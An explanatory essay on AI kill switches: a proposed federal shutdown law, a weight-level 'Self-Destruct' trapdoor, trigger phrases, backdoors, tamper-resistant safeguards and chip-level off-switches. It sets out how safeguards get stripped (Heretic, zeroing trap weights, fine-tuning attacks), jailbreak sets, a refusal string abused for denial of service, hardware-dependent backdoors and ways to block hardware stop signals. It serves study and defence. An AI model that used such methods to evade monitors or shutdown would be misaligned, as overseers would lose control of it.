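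SB 1047 would have applied to a developer that planned to publish its weights, because the shutdown duty began before training and did not depend on a hosted service. Once the weights were public, the developer would have had to shut down only its own copies. H.R. 9917 would exclude many such developers and does not specify what the rest would have to do. California's bill is clearer and would not have required developers to do anything impossible.

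### Whether the government should have this power

Supporters of the federal bill argue that no law guarantees that a company can shut down its own system. This gap looks small for hosted models, since Anthropic shut one down in an evening without such a law. The argument is stronger for systems that act with little supervision, because a company might not discover that it has lost control of its agents until it tries to stop them. A legal duty would at least give the company a reason to prepare.

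The other main argument in favour is about process. The critics who make it would let the government keep the power to shut down models, but would limit it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had, and asks who gets to shut down a model and on what evidence. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a defined procedure if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic objects to the June order but wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts.

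Others question the power itself. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government is very unlikely to use it in time to stop an intrusion and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require rather than compete on safety. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that every model has flaws that need patching, and asks whether officials will use a kill switch whenever someone finds a flaw.

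The bill partly addresses these objections. A newly discovered flaw would not be enough for an emergency order, the response would have to be proportionate, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. Thierer's point about timing is harder to address, because an order that can come only after an incident may come too late, but a power to act on predictions would be easier to abuse.

Political misuse is a real worry. Before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein quotes the Defense Secretary celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. That doesn't show that Lutnick acted from spite. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. But under H.R. 9917 the same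 Secretary would decide whether an incident had happened, choose the response and hear the first appeal. Terms such as "high-stakes context" are also open to wide interpretation. A rule that an order lapses after a few days unless a court extends it would reduce the risk, but the bill doesn't include one.

A shutdown also hurts legitimate users. Axios reported that losing the two models weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. The June shutdown supports this argument, because the technical fix was a better classifier, which Anthropic could perhaps have built while the models stayed online. Customers who fear another sudden shutdown also have a reason to switch to open-weight models. Frequent shutdowns could therefore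 move more activity, including hostile activity, to models that the government cannot shut down.

A limited statutory power seems better than another improvised export letter, as long as nobody expects it to control published weights. It is uncertain whether Congress will create one. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends. If it does not become law by 3 January 2027, it lapses and Lieu would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party will control.

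## The Self-Destruct experiment, a shutdown trap built into the weights

On a broad reading of H.R. 9917, a company could publish a model's weights only if it could still stop every copy. Researchers at Tel Aviv University have built something a little like such a switch. *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Destruct, a small change to a finished model's weights that makes the model fail when it receives a harmful prompt. The change is part of every copy and works offline, but nobody can trigger it remotely, and an owner who knows about it can remove it.

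Two other projects with confusingly similar names, *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) and *Self-Destructive Language Models*, are about training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Finding what only harmful prompts excite

As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token (a word or short piece of text) as a list of numbers. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the experiment, uses 2,048 numbers per token. Some combinations of these numbers, called directions, tend to increase in value when a prompt has a particular subject or tone.

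Katz and colleagues looked for directions that only harmful prompts use. In a model that represented each token with just three numbers, harmless prompts might produce (4, 2, 0) or (1, 5, 0), with the last number always near zero, while harmful prompts might produce something like (3, 2, 6). A trap that responds only to the last number would be triggered only by the harmful prompts.

With real models, the researchers did this in three steps:

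1. They recorded the model's internal activity on 500 harmless prompts and calculated which directions those prompts left almost unused.
2. They recorded its activity on 260 harmful prompts and, among the unused directions, picked the ones that these prompts excited most. They first sorted the harmful prompts into groups, because different kinds of harmful request may look different inside the model. Eight groups with one direction each worked well.
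3. They magnified the chosen directions enormously and added them to the weights of a single attention head, one of the many small units that a model uses to relate tokens to each other.

In the first step, if each prompt supplies one list of numbers, 500 prompts can use at most 500 of the 2,048 independent directions in Llama-3.2-1B, leaving over 1,500 unused. Some of those will be unused only because the sample was small, and other harmless prompts may well activate them.

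### How the overflow stops the model

An attention head turns each token's numbers into two new lists, a query and a key. It multiplies the matching entries of a query and a key and adds up the results to get a score, which determines how much one token draws on another. Self-Destruct adds the magnified directions to the weights that produce both lists, so a harmful prompt produces very large numbers in both the query and the key.

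All ten models in the experiment store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent anything above about 3.39 × 10³⁸. The square root of that limit is about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. A query and a key of that length each fit easily within the format, but if they point the same way, their product lands on the limit:

(1.84 × 10¹⁹) × (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.39 × 10³⁸

For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers magnified the chosen directions by 10¹⁸. Suppose a harmful prompt activates those directions with a strength of 20. The query and key then each have a length of 2 × 10¹⁹, and their product is 4 × 10³⁸, which is too large to store. A harmless prompt with a strength of 1 would give 10³⁶, about 1/340 of the largest storable value. That score is still huge, but the head then converts its scores into shares that add up to one, so it can distort only how this one head divides its attention. The right magnification,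 which varies by model, is high enough that harmful prompts cause failures but low enough that harmless ones don't.

When the product exceeds the limit, the hardware records it as infinity. Arithmetic on infinity then produces a value meaning "not a number", which spreads through the remaining layers until the program has no valid probabilities for the next token. With PyTorch, a common framework for running models, a program that picks tokens at random stops with an error, while one that always picks the most probable token repeats a single token forever, which for Llama 3 means a line of exclamation marks. The failure usually comes at the first token, so the user gets none of the answer.

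The name "Self-Destruct" overstates this. The overflow does not change the weights, so the owner can restart the program and ask for something else.

### What the tests found

Katz and colleagues tested models of 1 to 14 billion weights from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used another 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to choose the layer, the head and the magnification. Each model's difference score is the share of harmful prompts it refused minus the share of harmless ones. Refusing 98 of 100 harmful prompts and 1 of 100 harmless ones would score 0.97. Every model scored at least 0.97, and most of those with 7 billion weights or more reached 0.99. These scores are probably too high, since the researchers chose the settings using prompts from the same test set.

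A harder test used 100 prompts from each of four attack collections. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, PromptInject contains attempts to override the model's instructions, and AutoDAN and PAIR contain automatically generated jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The published figures, averaged over all models and collections, give an attack success rate of about 20% for the original models and a little under 6% for the modified ones. The benefit varied a lot. Success against Mistral-7B fell from 45% to 8%, but against Llama-3.2-1B it fell only from 16% to 12%, and PromptInject worked better than before.

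The researchers also compared the trap with other defences, such as having the model judge whether a prompt is harmful. They state that Self-Destruct had the lowest attack success rate on every model except Llama-3.2-1B, but their detailed figures show that another defence did better on Falcon3-7B too. These other defences offer little protection for open weights, because they are extra steps in the surrounding program and a hostile user would leave them out.

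None of the four collections includes a series of small tasks like PromptLock's. A request to list the files in a folder looks harmless on its own. The trap responds to the model's internal activity on a prompt, so it would probably miss an attack split into such requests.

The trap also produced false alarms. On four sets of ordinary questions about science and everyday life, the modified models refused about 6% of the time, compared with under 1% for the originals. Llama-3.2-3B refused 36% of the questions in the set that tests common sense about physical objects. The accuracy results are harder to trust. Falcon3-7B's score on a science test rose from 42% to 86% after the researchers added the trap, which has no obvious way to teach a model science. The original model may have given answers in a form that the marking system didn't recognise.

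A false alarm about once every 17 questions would be a serious nuisance in daily use, enough to make many honest owners want to remove the trap.

### Fine-tuning, and an owner who knows about the trap

Katz and colleagues tried to disable the trap by fine-tuning the modified models on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and a general set of instructions. They varied the training method, batch size and hardware. Every run failed at the first step because the huge weights made the training calculations invalid. The weights also blocked a type of jailbreak that uses the same calculations to search for a working prompt.

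The trap affects everyone who fine-tunes the model. A law firm could not fine-tune it on its own contracts, even though that data is harmless. The trap would only delay a competent team. If Llama had contained it, the engineers behind ChatBIT would have seen their training run fail immediately and looked for the cause.

The trap's enormous values are easy to spot, because ordinary weights in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 have no more than two digits before the decimal point. Katz and colleagues say that an informed user with access to the weights can find the altered values and set them to zero. This takes no retraining, and only one person has to do it. A repaired copy could then spread online, as "uncensored" models do, and reach people who had never heard of the trap.

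The researchers did not test quantization, which many home users rely on. FP16, another common 16-bit format, has a maximum of 65,504, so converting the model to it would probably turn the trap's weights into infinities and break the model for every prompt. Four-bit formats usually use one scale for a block of neighbouring weights, so one huge value could round the others in its block to zero. If the conversion software cuts off extreme values instead, it might remove the trap without the user noticing.

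Differences between machines seem to matter less. In the paper's list of limitations, the authors say they did not evaluate the trap across different hardware, but in an appendix they report that it behaved identically on six types of Nvidia chip, on Apple's chips and in vLLM, a popular program for running models. The trap's effect still depends on how the program running the model handles invalid numbers, and the user chooses that program.

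### Automatic traps and remote commands

A remote switch lets someone respond to events after release, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5 and later restored it. Self-Destruct is an automatic trap, and the developer must choose what sets it off before publishing the weights. In copies people have already downloaded, the developer can't add new types of attack to the trap or exempt a hospital or security team. The developer also never learns when the trap has gone off. A government order to activate Self-Destruct would have no effect, because the developer can't trigger it remotely.

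DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model, already has a behaviour that resembles an automatic trap. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, with no outside filter. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", but it is a trained refusal, and DeepSeek cannot control when it operates on someone else's computer. CrowdStrike thinks the refusal may have come from training the model to comply with Chinese content rules.

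### Secret phrases and dates

A trap triggered by a secret phrase is closer to a shutdown command, because someone could decide when to use it. To build one, Katz and colleagues replaced the harmful calibration prompts with harmless sentences that ended in a chosen string. With the phrase "CRASH THE SYSTEM", the difference score was 1 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.97 on Qwen2.5-3B. Random strings of 12 to 20 characters scored nearly 1 on Gemma and 0.95 on Qwen. The researchers proposed this version for identifying models, but the phrase would also stop a model from working.

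The phrase is hard to get into an offline copy. The developer has no connection to the copy and a hostile user will not type the phrase, so it would have to come from someone else whose text the model reads. When a criminal group sells access to its model, an undercover buyer could send the phrase, though the group could restart the program within minutes. A company could hide the phrase in decoy documents, in case an attacker's model searches its files as PromptLock did. Decoys would not have stopped LameHug, which sent Qwen instructions that LameHug's makers had written in advance. Outsiders also could not easily reach a model on a military research institution's internal network.

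There is good evidence that a trigger phrase can work when it appears in text a model reads. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a phrase that made its hosted Claude models refuse, so they could test how their own software handled refusals. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr found that anyone could put this phrase on a web page and Claude would end a conversation if it read the page.

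A stop phrase is hard for a defender to keep secret. If thousands of companies put it in their documents, attackers will learn it too, and they can have their program delete it before the text reaches the model. If only the developer knows the phrase, its first successful use will probably reveal it, because the prompt that caused the failure is on the attacker's machine.

A date trigger would make a model stop working after, say, 1 January 2028. This wouldn't solve the delivery problem, because weights contain no clock. The date has to reach the model in the prompt, if the surrounding program includes it there, or in other text the model processes, such as an email. The user can leave the date out or supply a false one. Katz and colleagues tested only phrases, so their results don't show how reliably the trap could detect a date, let alone every date after a cut-off.

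A shutdown date would also disable every user's copy on the same day, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal, and the criminal is more likely to have prepared for it.

### The backdoor objection

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that people may see a hidden shutdown trigger as a backdoor (a concealed behaviour that a particular input sets off) and that others could misuse the technique.

Claude's test phrase shows how this can happen even when a developer means no harm. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that an outsider who slipped the phrase into a support ticket or a log file could halt any automated process that used Claude to read it. If the software kept the conversation history, every later request would fail too. Olejnik points out that someone could put such a phrase in a document to end an automated assessment before its checks had run. Anthropic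 had disabled the phrase by May 2026, and because Claude is hosted, customers did not have to replace anything. The developer of an open-weight model could only publish a corrected version and hope that people switched to it.

Attackers can trigger the trap without knowing a secret phrase if it responds to harmful subjects in general. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, from June 2026, describes spyware that opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text didn't affect how the spyware ran and was apparently meant to make AI security tools refuse to analyse the file. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* adds that the malware had infected legitimate tools for biological research. Conventional scanners could still detect it.

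Self-Destruct would make this trick more effective. A security tool built on a modified model could fail outright on the most important file to examine. Defenders routinely handle malicious material, so they would set off the trap more often than most users. A trap in the open-weight models that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in could have blocked that work until someone removed it.

Hidden triggers also make models harder to trust. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) note that users have no clear way to check a downloaded model for a backdoor if they lack its training data, a clean copy of the weights and the trigger. Hasan and Hossain are testing a method that feeds a model's output back into it, but a user who finds a hidden trigger must still work out whether it is a safety feature or sabotage.

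Some triggers would escape an ordinary inspection. Different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently, and in *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a model to amplify those differences until its behaviour depended on the type of machine running it. Given identical prompts, it was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target machine, so an auditor using another type of machine could find nothing wrong. Nobody has to send the model this kind of trigger, but it would make a poor kill switch because honest and hostile users buy the same machines.

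Self-Destruct is a fairly mild case because its huge weights are easy to spot. A developer would also lose little by disclosing the trap and publishing the calibration prompts, since an informed owner can find it anyway. Katz and colleagues suggest spreading future traps over several layers to make them harder to disable. That might slow down a hostile owner, but it could also make it harder for an honest owner to inspect the trap, leaving them to rely on the developer's account of what triggers it.

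## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

An informed owner can disable Self-Destruct by setting a few weights to zero. Removing a model's refusals takes about as little effort, and many people do it. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reprints a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. The Financial Times used a free tool called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In tests by the newspaper and the security company Alice, altered models also answered prompts about biological weapons and malware.

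Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. Nobody seems to have checked those figures, and the downloads could come from far fewer than 13 million people. But WXXI News reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with the technique that Heretic automates, up from about 600 in 2024. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

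Researchers have tried three main ways to build more durable safeguards into the weights. They have trained models to be bad at learning harmful tasks, simulated attacks during training, and kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Making a model a poor starting point

*Self-Destructing Models*, by Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford, set a demanding goal. The released model should help an attacker so little with a chosen harmful task that he might as well start with a blank model, meaning the same network with random weights. For an attacker with n training examples, the researchers define the released model's advantage as:

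advantage = best score after fine-tuning the released model − best score after training a blank model

Suppose an attacker with 100 examples can reach 85% accuracy starting from the released model and 60% starting from an untrained one. The released model then gives the attacker a 25-point advantage, which the defence aims to reduce to zero or below. The researchers defined a similar measure for computing power but did not test it.

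Their training method repeats four steps:

1. Take a copy of the model and fine-tune it briefly on the harmful task, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now does that task.
3. Adjust the original model so that the next attacked copy will do worse, while keeping the original good at a desired task.
4. Improve the simulated attacker too, so that the model doesn't just learn to beat a weak one.

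The experiment used a tiny language model and a collection of professional biographies in which the researchers had replaced all the pronouns with neutral ones. The model had to stay good at identifying a person's profession but become useless for identifying gender. The researchers gave each attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings. The protected model did no better than a blank one at identifying gender, however many examples the attacker had. An older method, which removes information from the model without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect.

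Training the model against simulated attacks of 16 fine-tuning steps protected it against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. But the experiment covered only one harmful task and one desired task, and the developer has to name the harmful task in advance and collect data on it. The researchers also trained the model directly on the desired task, so they didn't show that an honest user could still adapt it to a new one.

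### Rehearsing the attack on a larger model

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a similar idea to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their method, called TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. It then searches for weights θ that minimise:

λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

The term attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about dangerous text. L₂ is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as before. The two λ values set the balance between protection and ordinary ability.

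The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to make the attacked model as wrong as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Trying to make the model uncertain instead seemed to fix this.

They tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but don't ask for anything directly dangerous, and guessing scores 25%. The researchers ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, most of them for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show general knowledge outside the restricted subject.

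| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the same biology attacks, the best earlier method was back up to 61.3% on average, so TAR looked like a big improvement. But TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, which would be hard to accept for a developer whose rivals give away undamaged models.

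TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Running the same attacks again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR using its published model and code. Henderson, who had proposed self-destructing models, co-wrote the paper.

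Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the biology version five times each, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of the training. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the reruns, the best attempt at each attack scored over 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original results fell within the range of the reruns, so TAR's developers had reported real outcomes, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again with another seed.

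Sometimes an attacker didn't need to tamper with the model. An early release of TAR scored near 25% on the biology questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. A later release fixed this problem but was too cautious with harmless biology questions.

The most damaging result came from fine-tuning a TAR-protected model on text that TAR was not meant to affect. The text contained none of the restricted knowledge, but training on it largely restored the model's score on the restricted questions, so the model must still have had that knowledge. RepNoise, another defence meant to remove harmful information, failed in a similar way after training on 100 harmless examples.

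Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. If an attacker gets past those steps, the knowledge comes back. TAR's developers, however, had chosen their training objective partly to avoid a defence that only worked at the start. Self-Destruct's overflow likewise blocks fine-tuning at the first step and leaves the model's knowledge in place.

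Averaging results across attacks can hide such weaknesses. Suppose 24 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25%, the level of random guessing, and two others restore it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which suggests the defence works, but an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that succeeded. Qi and colleagues examined a version of TAR's evaluation with 28 attacks, only two of which used the type of fine-tuning that largely defeated the defence.

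Researchers have compared a sound claim about a safeguard to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. TAR did make some attacks harder, and a developer could honestly say which ones. The results don't support a general claim that attackers cannot restore the blocked knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

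In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. They removed documents on certain biological topics from the training data but kept the usual training objective of predicting the next piece of text.

Their full filter works in two steps. A program first searches each document for terms on a list of suspicious words. Documents with fewer than two matches, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that seem to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that the word search flags, about 8% of those in the main training stage.

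The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the restricted topics, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

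They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the restricted topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though TAR had failed this kind of test. One type of attack, which manipulates a model's internal activity directly, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format.

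The 305 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the number used to train the models, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a very large attack. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rents for about $3 an hour.

Good data probably costs far more than the chips. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting suitable text for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect, but nobody has established how much such material an attacker would need.

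### Why a refusal is easier to remove than knowledge is to restore

A model learns most of what it knows in its first, large round of training. The developer usually teaches it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, with far fewer examples. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Someone who removes the refusal doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or biology, because that knowledge is already in the weights. A small change in behaviour can therefore expose knowledge on many subjects at once.

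*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. To restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find accurate text on the subject and train the model on it, and teaching the model one fact won't necessarily teach it the next. Training on harmless text can undo refusals by making the model more willing to answer, but it can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain.

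This also suggests limits to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request. In their tests, models trained on data filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation is plausible, though they describe it as speculation.

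Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics, and that one study found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The reasons are unclear because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material might fail to detect when someone is using it for harm.

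Filtering would have done little to prevent most of the documented misuse. CopyCop needed a model that could rewrite news stories, and LameHug needed one that could write ordinary system commands. A developer could not remove those abilities without ruining the model for everyone else. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Biological weapons are probably a better target, since few users need the most dangerous details.

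### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because finding an answer in a passage takes general reading ability, which the filter had left intact. A user could supply such a passage by pasting it in or connecting the model to a search tool.

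Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped with this. It trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a restricted subject, so it struggles to answer even when the prompt contains the answer. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted the questions that came with summaries. But fine-tuning, even on harmless text, quickly undid circuit breaking when it was the only safeguard. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied passages, the safeguards failed in every model they tested.

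They suggest that this matters less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring when a capable model can search hundreds of papers, compare them and explain them to a beginner. The models in this experiment were too weak to show how much this would help.

### Newer results

Research from 2026 mostly favours adding safeguards during the original training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering training data the safer option as long as finished models lack robust safeguards. A developer could publish the weights of a filtered model and offer the full version only to trusted users through a hosted service.

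In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals, adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. The model was small, and the unwanted text was ordinary medical research, used as a stand-in for something dangerous. If the result holds for large models, getting enough data would be a much bigger obstacle for attackers.

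Some evidence suggests that filtering doesn't weaken as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger models. Today's leading open models are far larger. The same paper notes that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models, left certain viral data out of training before anyone had measured how well this resists tampering.

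Testing has become more systematic too. *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine tampering attacks to 21 open-weight models, which should make it harder for developers to make a defence look good by picking convenient attacks. But a benchmark can't include every attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal activity with fewer resources and without changing the weights.

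### The cheapest way past a safeguard

According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the job sufficiently onerous. The useful measure of tamper resistance is therefore cost, including computing power, data, skill and any damage to the finished model. An attacker will take the cheapest route that works:

cost of defeating a safeguard = min(cost of each successful attack, cost of switching to a comparable model without the safeguard)

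The second part limits how much protecting one model can raise an attacker's costs. If another developer offers an equally capable model with the dangerous knowledge intact, the attacker can use that one, so spending millions to protect the first adds almost nothing to those costs. Filtering would then help only if most leading developers did it, and the strongest open-weight models come from several companies in more than one country.

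As with Self-Destruct, only the first person to succeed has to bear the cost. A group might spend $50,000 on data to restore a filtered model and then publish the result for anyone to use. That cost could still stop a lone amateur if nobody has published a restored copy.

A kill switch in the weights is only as secure as the easiest modification that disables it. It is vulnerable because, like a refusal, it is a reaction that the developer has added to a working model. An attacker only has to remove the reaction, without supplying any missing knowledge. Even an honest user might remove it by accident, just as fine-tuning on harmless text removed the safeguards added by TAR and circuit breaking.

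Filtering can't protect a kill switch, because it works by leaving something out and a switch has to be present. A developer could use a method like TAR, training the model against simulated attempts to remove the switch. None of these experiments tried that, and TAR's record suggests that the switch would fail against an attack not simulated in training, or if someone repeated a simulated attack and got lucky.

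Like Self-Destruct, filtering doesn't let anyone intervene after release. The developer also has to choose what to block even earlier, before training, perhaps months before anyone finds out how people will misuse the model.

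## Putting the off-switch in the chip

A chip's circuits are much harder for its owner to edit than a model's weights. A switch in the hardware would also let someone stop the machines running a model after its release.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on every AI chip. Each block controls a simple job that the chip needs constantly, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the job runs only while the block has current permission. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Petrie doesn't report building or simulating a block.

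### One licence, from issue to expiry

Suppose a data centre switches on a new chip on Monday morning. Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero, so the chip can't do any useful work yet. Each block then goes through these steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce. The chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
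2. If the authoriser is willing to let the owner use the chip, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key, a secret number that it never shares.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. A public key can check signatures but can't create them, so reading it off the chip doesn't help a forger.
4. The block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, say enough for a day of heavy use, and starts work. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
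5. On Tuesday morning the allowance reaches zero and the block stops, unless the owner has obtained another licence for a new nonce.

If the owner submits Monday's licence again on Tuesday, the block rejects it because the nonce has changed. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years:

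10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10¹² licences

The chance that a new nonce matches any of the old ones is then about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵, because of a slip in the multiplication that makes no practical difference.)

The authoriser shuts the chip down by no longer signing licences for it. Petrie chose this arrangement because a stop signal might never reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The drawback is that licences lasting several days, which protect honest customers from a network failure, also give a hostile owner several more days of use.

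Owners might also save up licences. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that regulators could issue new licences only after an owner proves that the old ones have been used. That design relies on security features the H100 already seems to have, so it could be deployed sooner. But it has single points of failure that a skilled physical attack might exploit.

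### A switch that waits for a signal

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, takes the opposite approach. The chip keeps running until an outside monitor sends a 64-byte message to stop or slow down. A small circuit, hidden from the operating system and the AI model, inspects data on its way to memory. It checks that the message came from someone with the right secret key and uses a counter to reject old messages.

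Forzani wrote the circuit in RTL, a code description that engineers can simulate and later turn into a chip layout, and added it to two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both much simpler than an H100. In tests, the switch accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and turned computing on and off. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly 1.4 microseconds at one gigahertz. This work goes further than Petrie's proposal, but Forzani did not test a manufactured chip.

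When someone runs an open-weight model offline, how quickly a switch acts matters less than what happens when no message arrives. An owner who disconnects a chip with Petrie's blocks soon runs out of licences, but an owner who keeps the monitor's messages from reaching Forzani's switch can carry on. Forzani tried hiding the message in natural-sounding sentences that the chip would decode, but statistical analysis could pick out the sentences, and the decoding looked different from the model's normal operation. Forzani's switch seems better suited to a data centre operator who wants to stop their own AI system from getting around software controls.

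### Stopping a chip or stopping a model

Neither switch can detect which model is running. A security block cannot easily distinguish a hospital's additions from those of a group of hackers. Withholding a licence stops all of the chip's work. The authoriser therefore has to know who is misusing which chip, and an offline copy of a model provides very little evidence of this.

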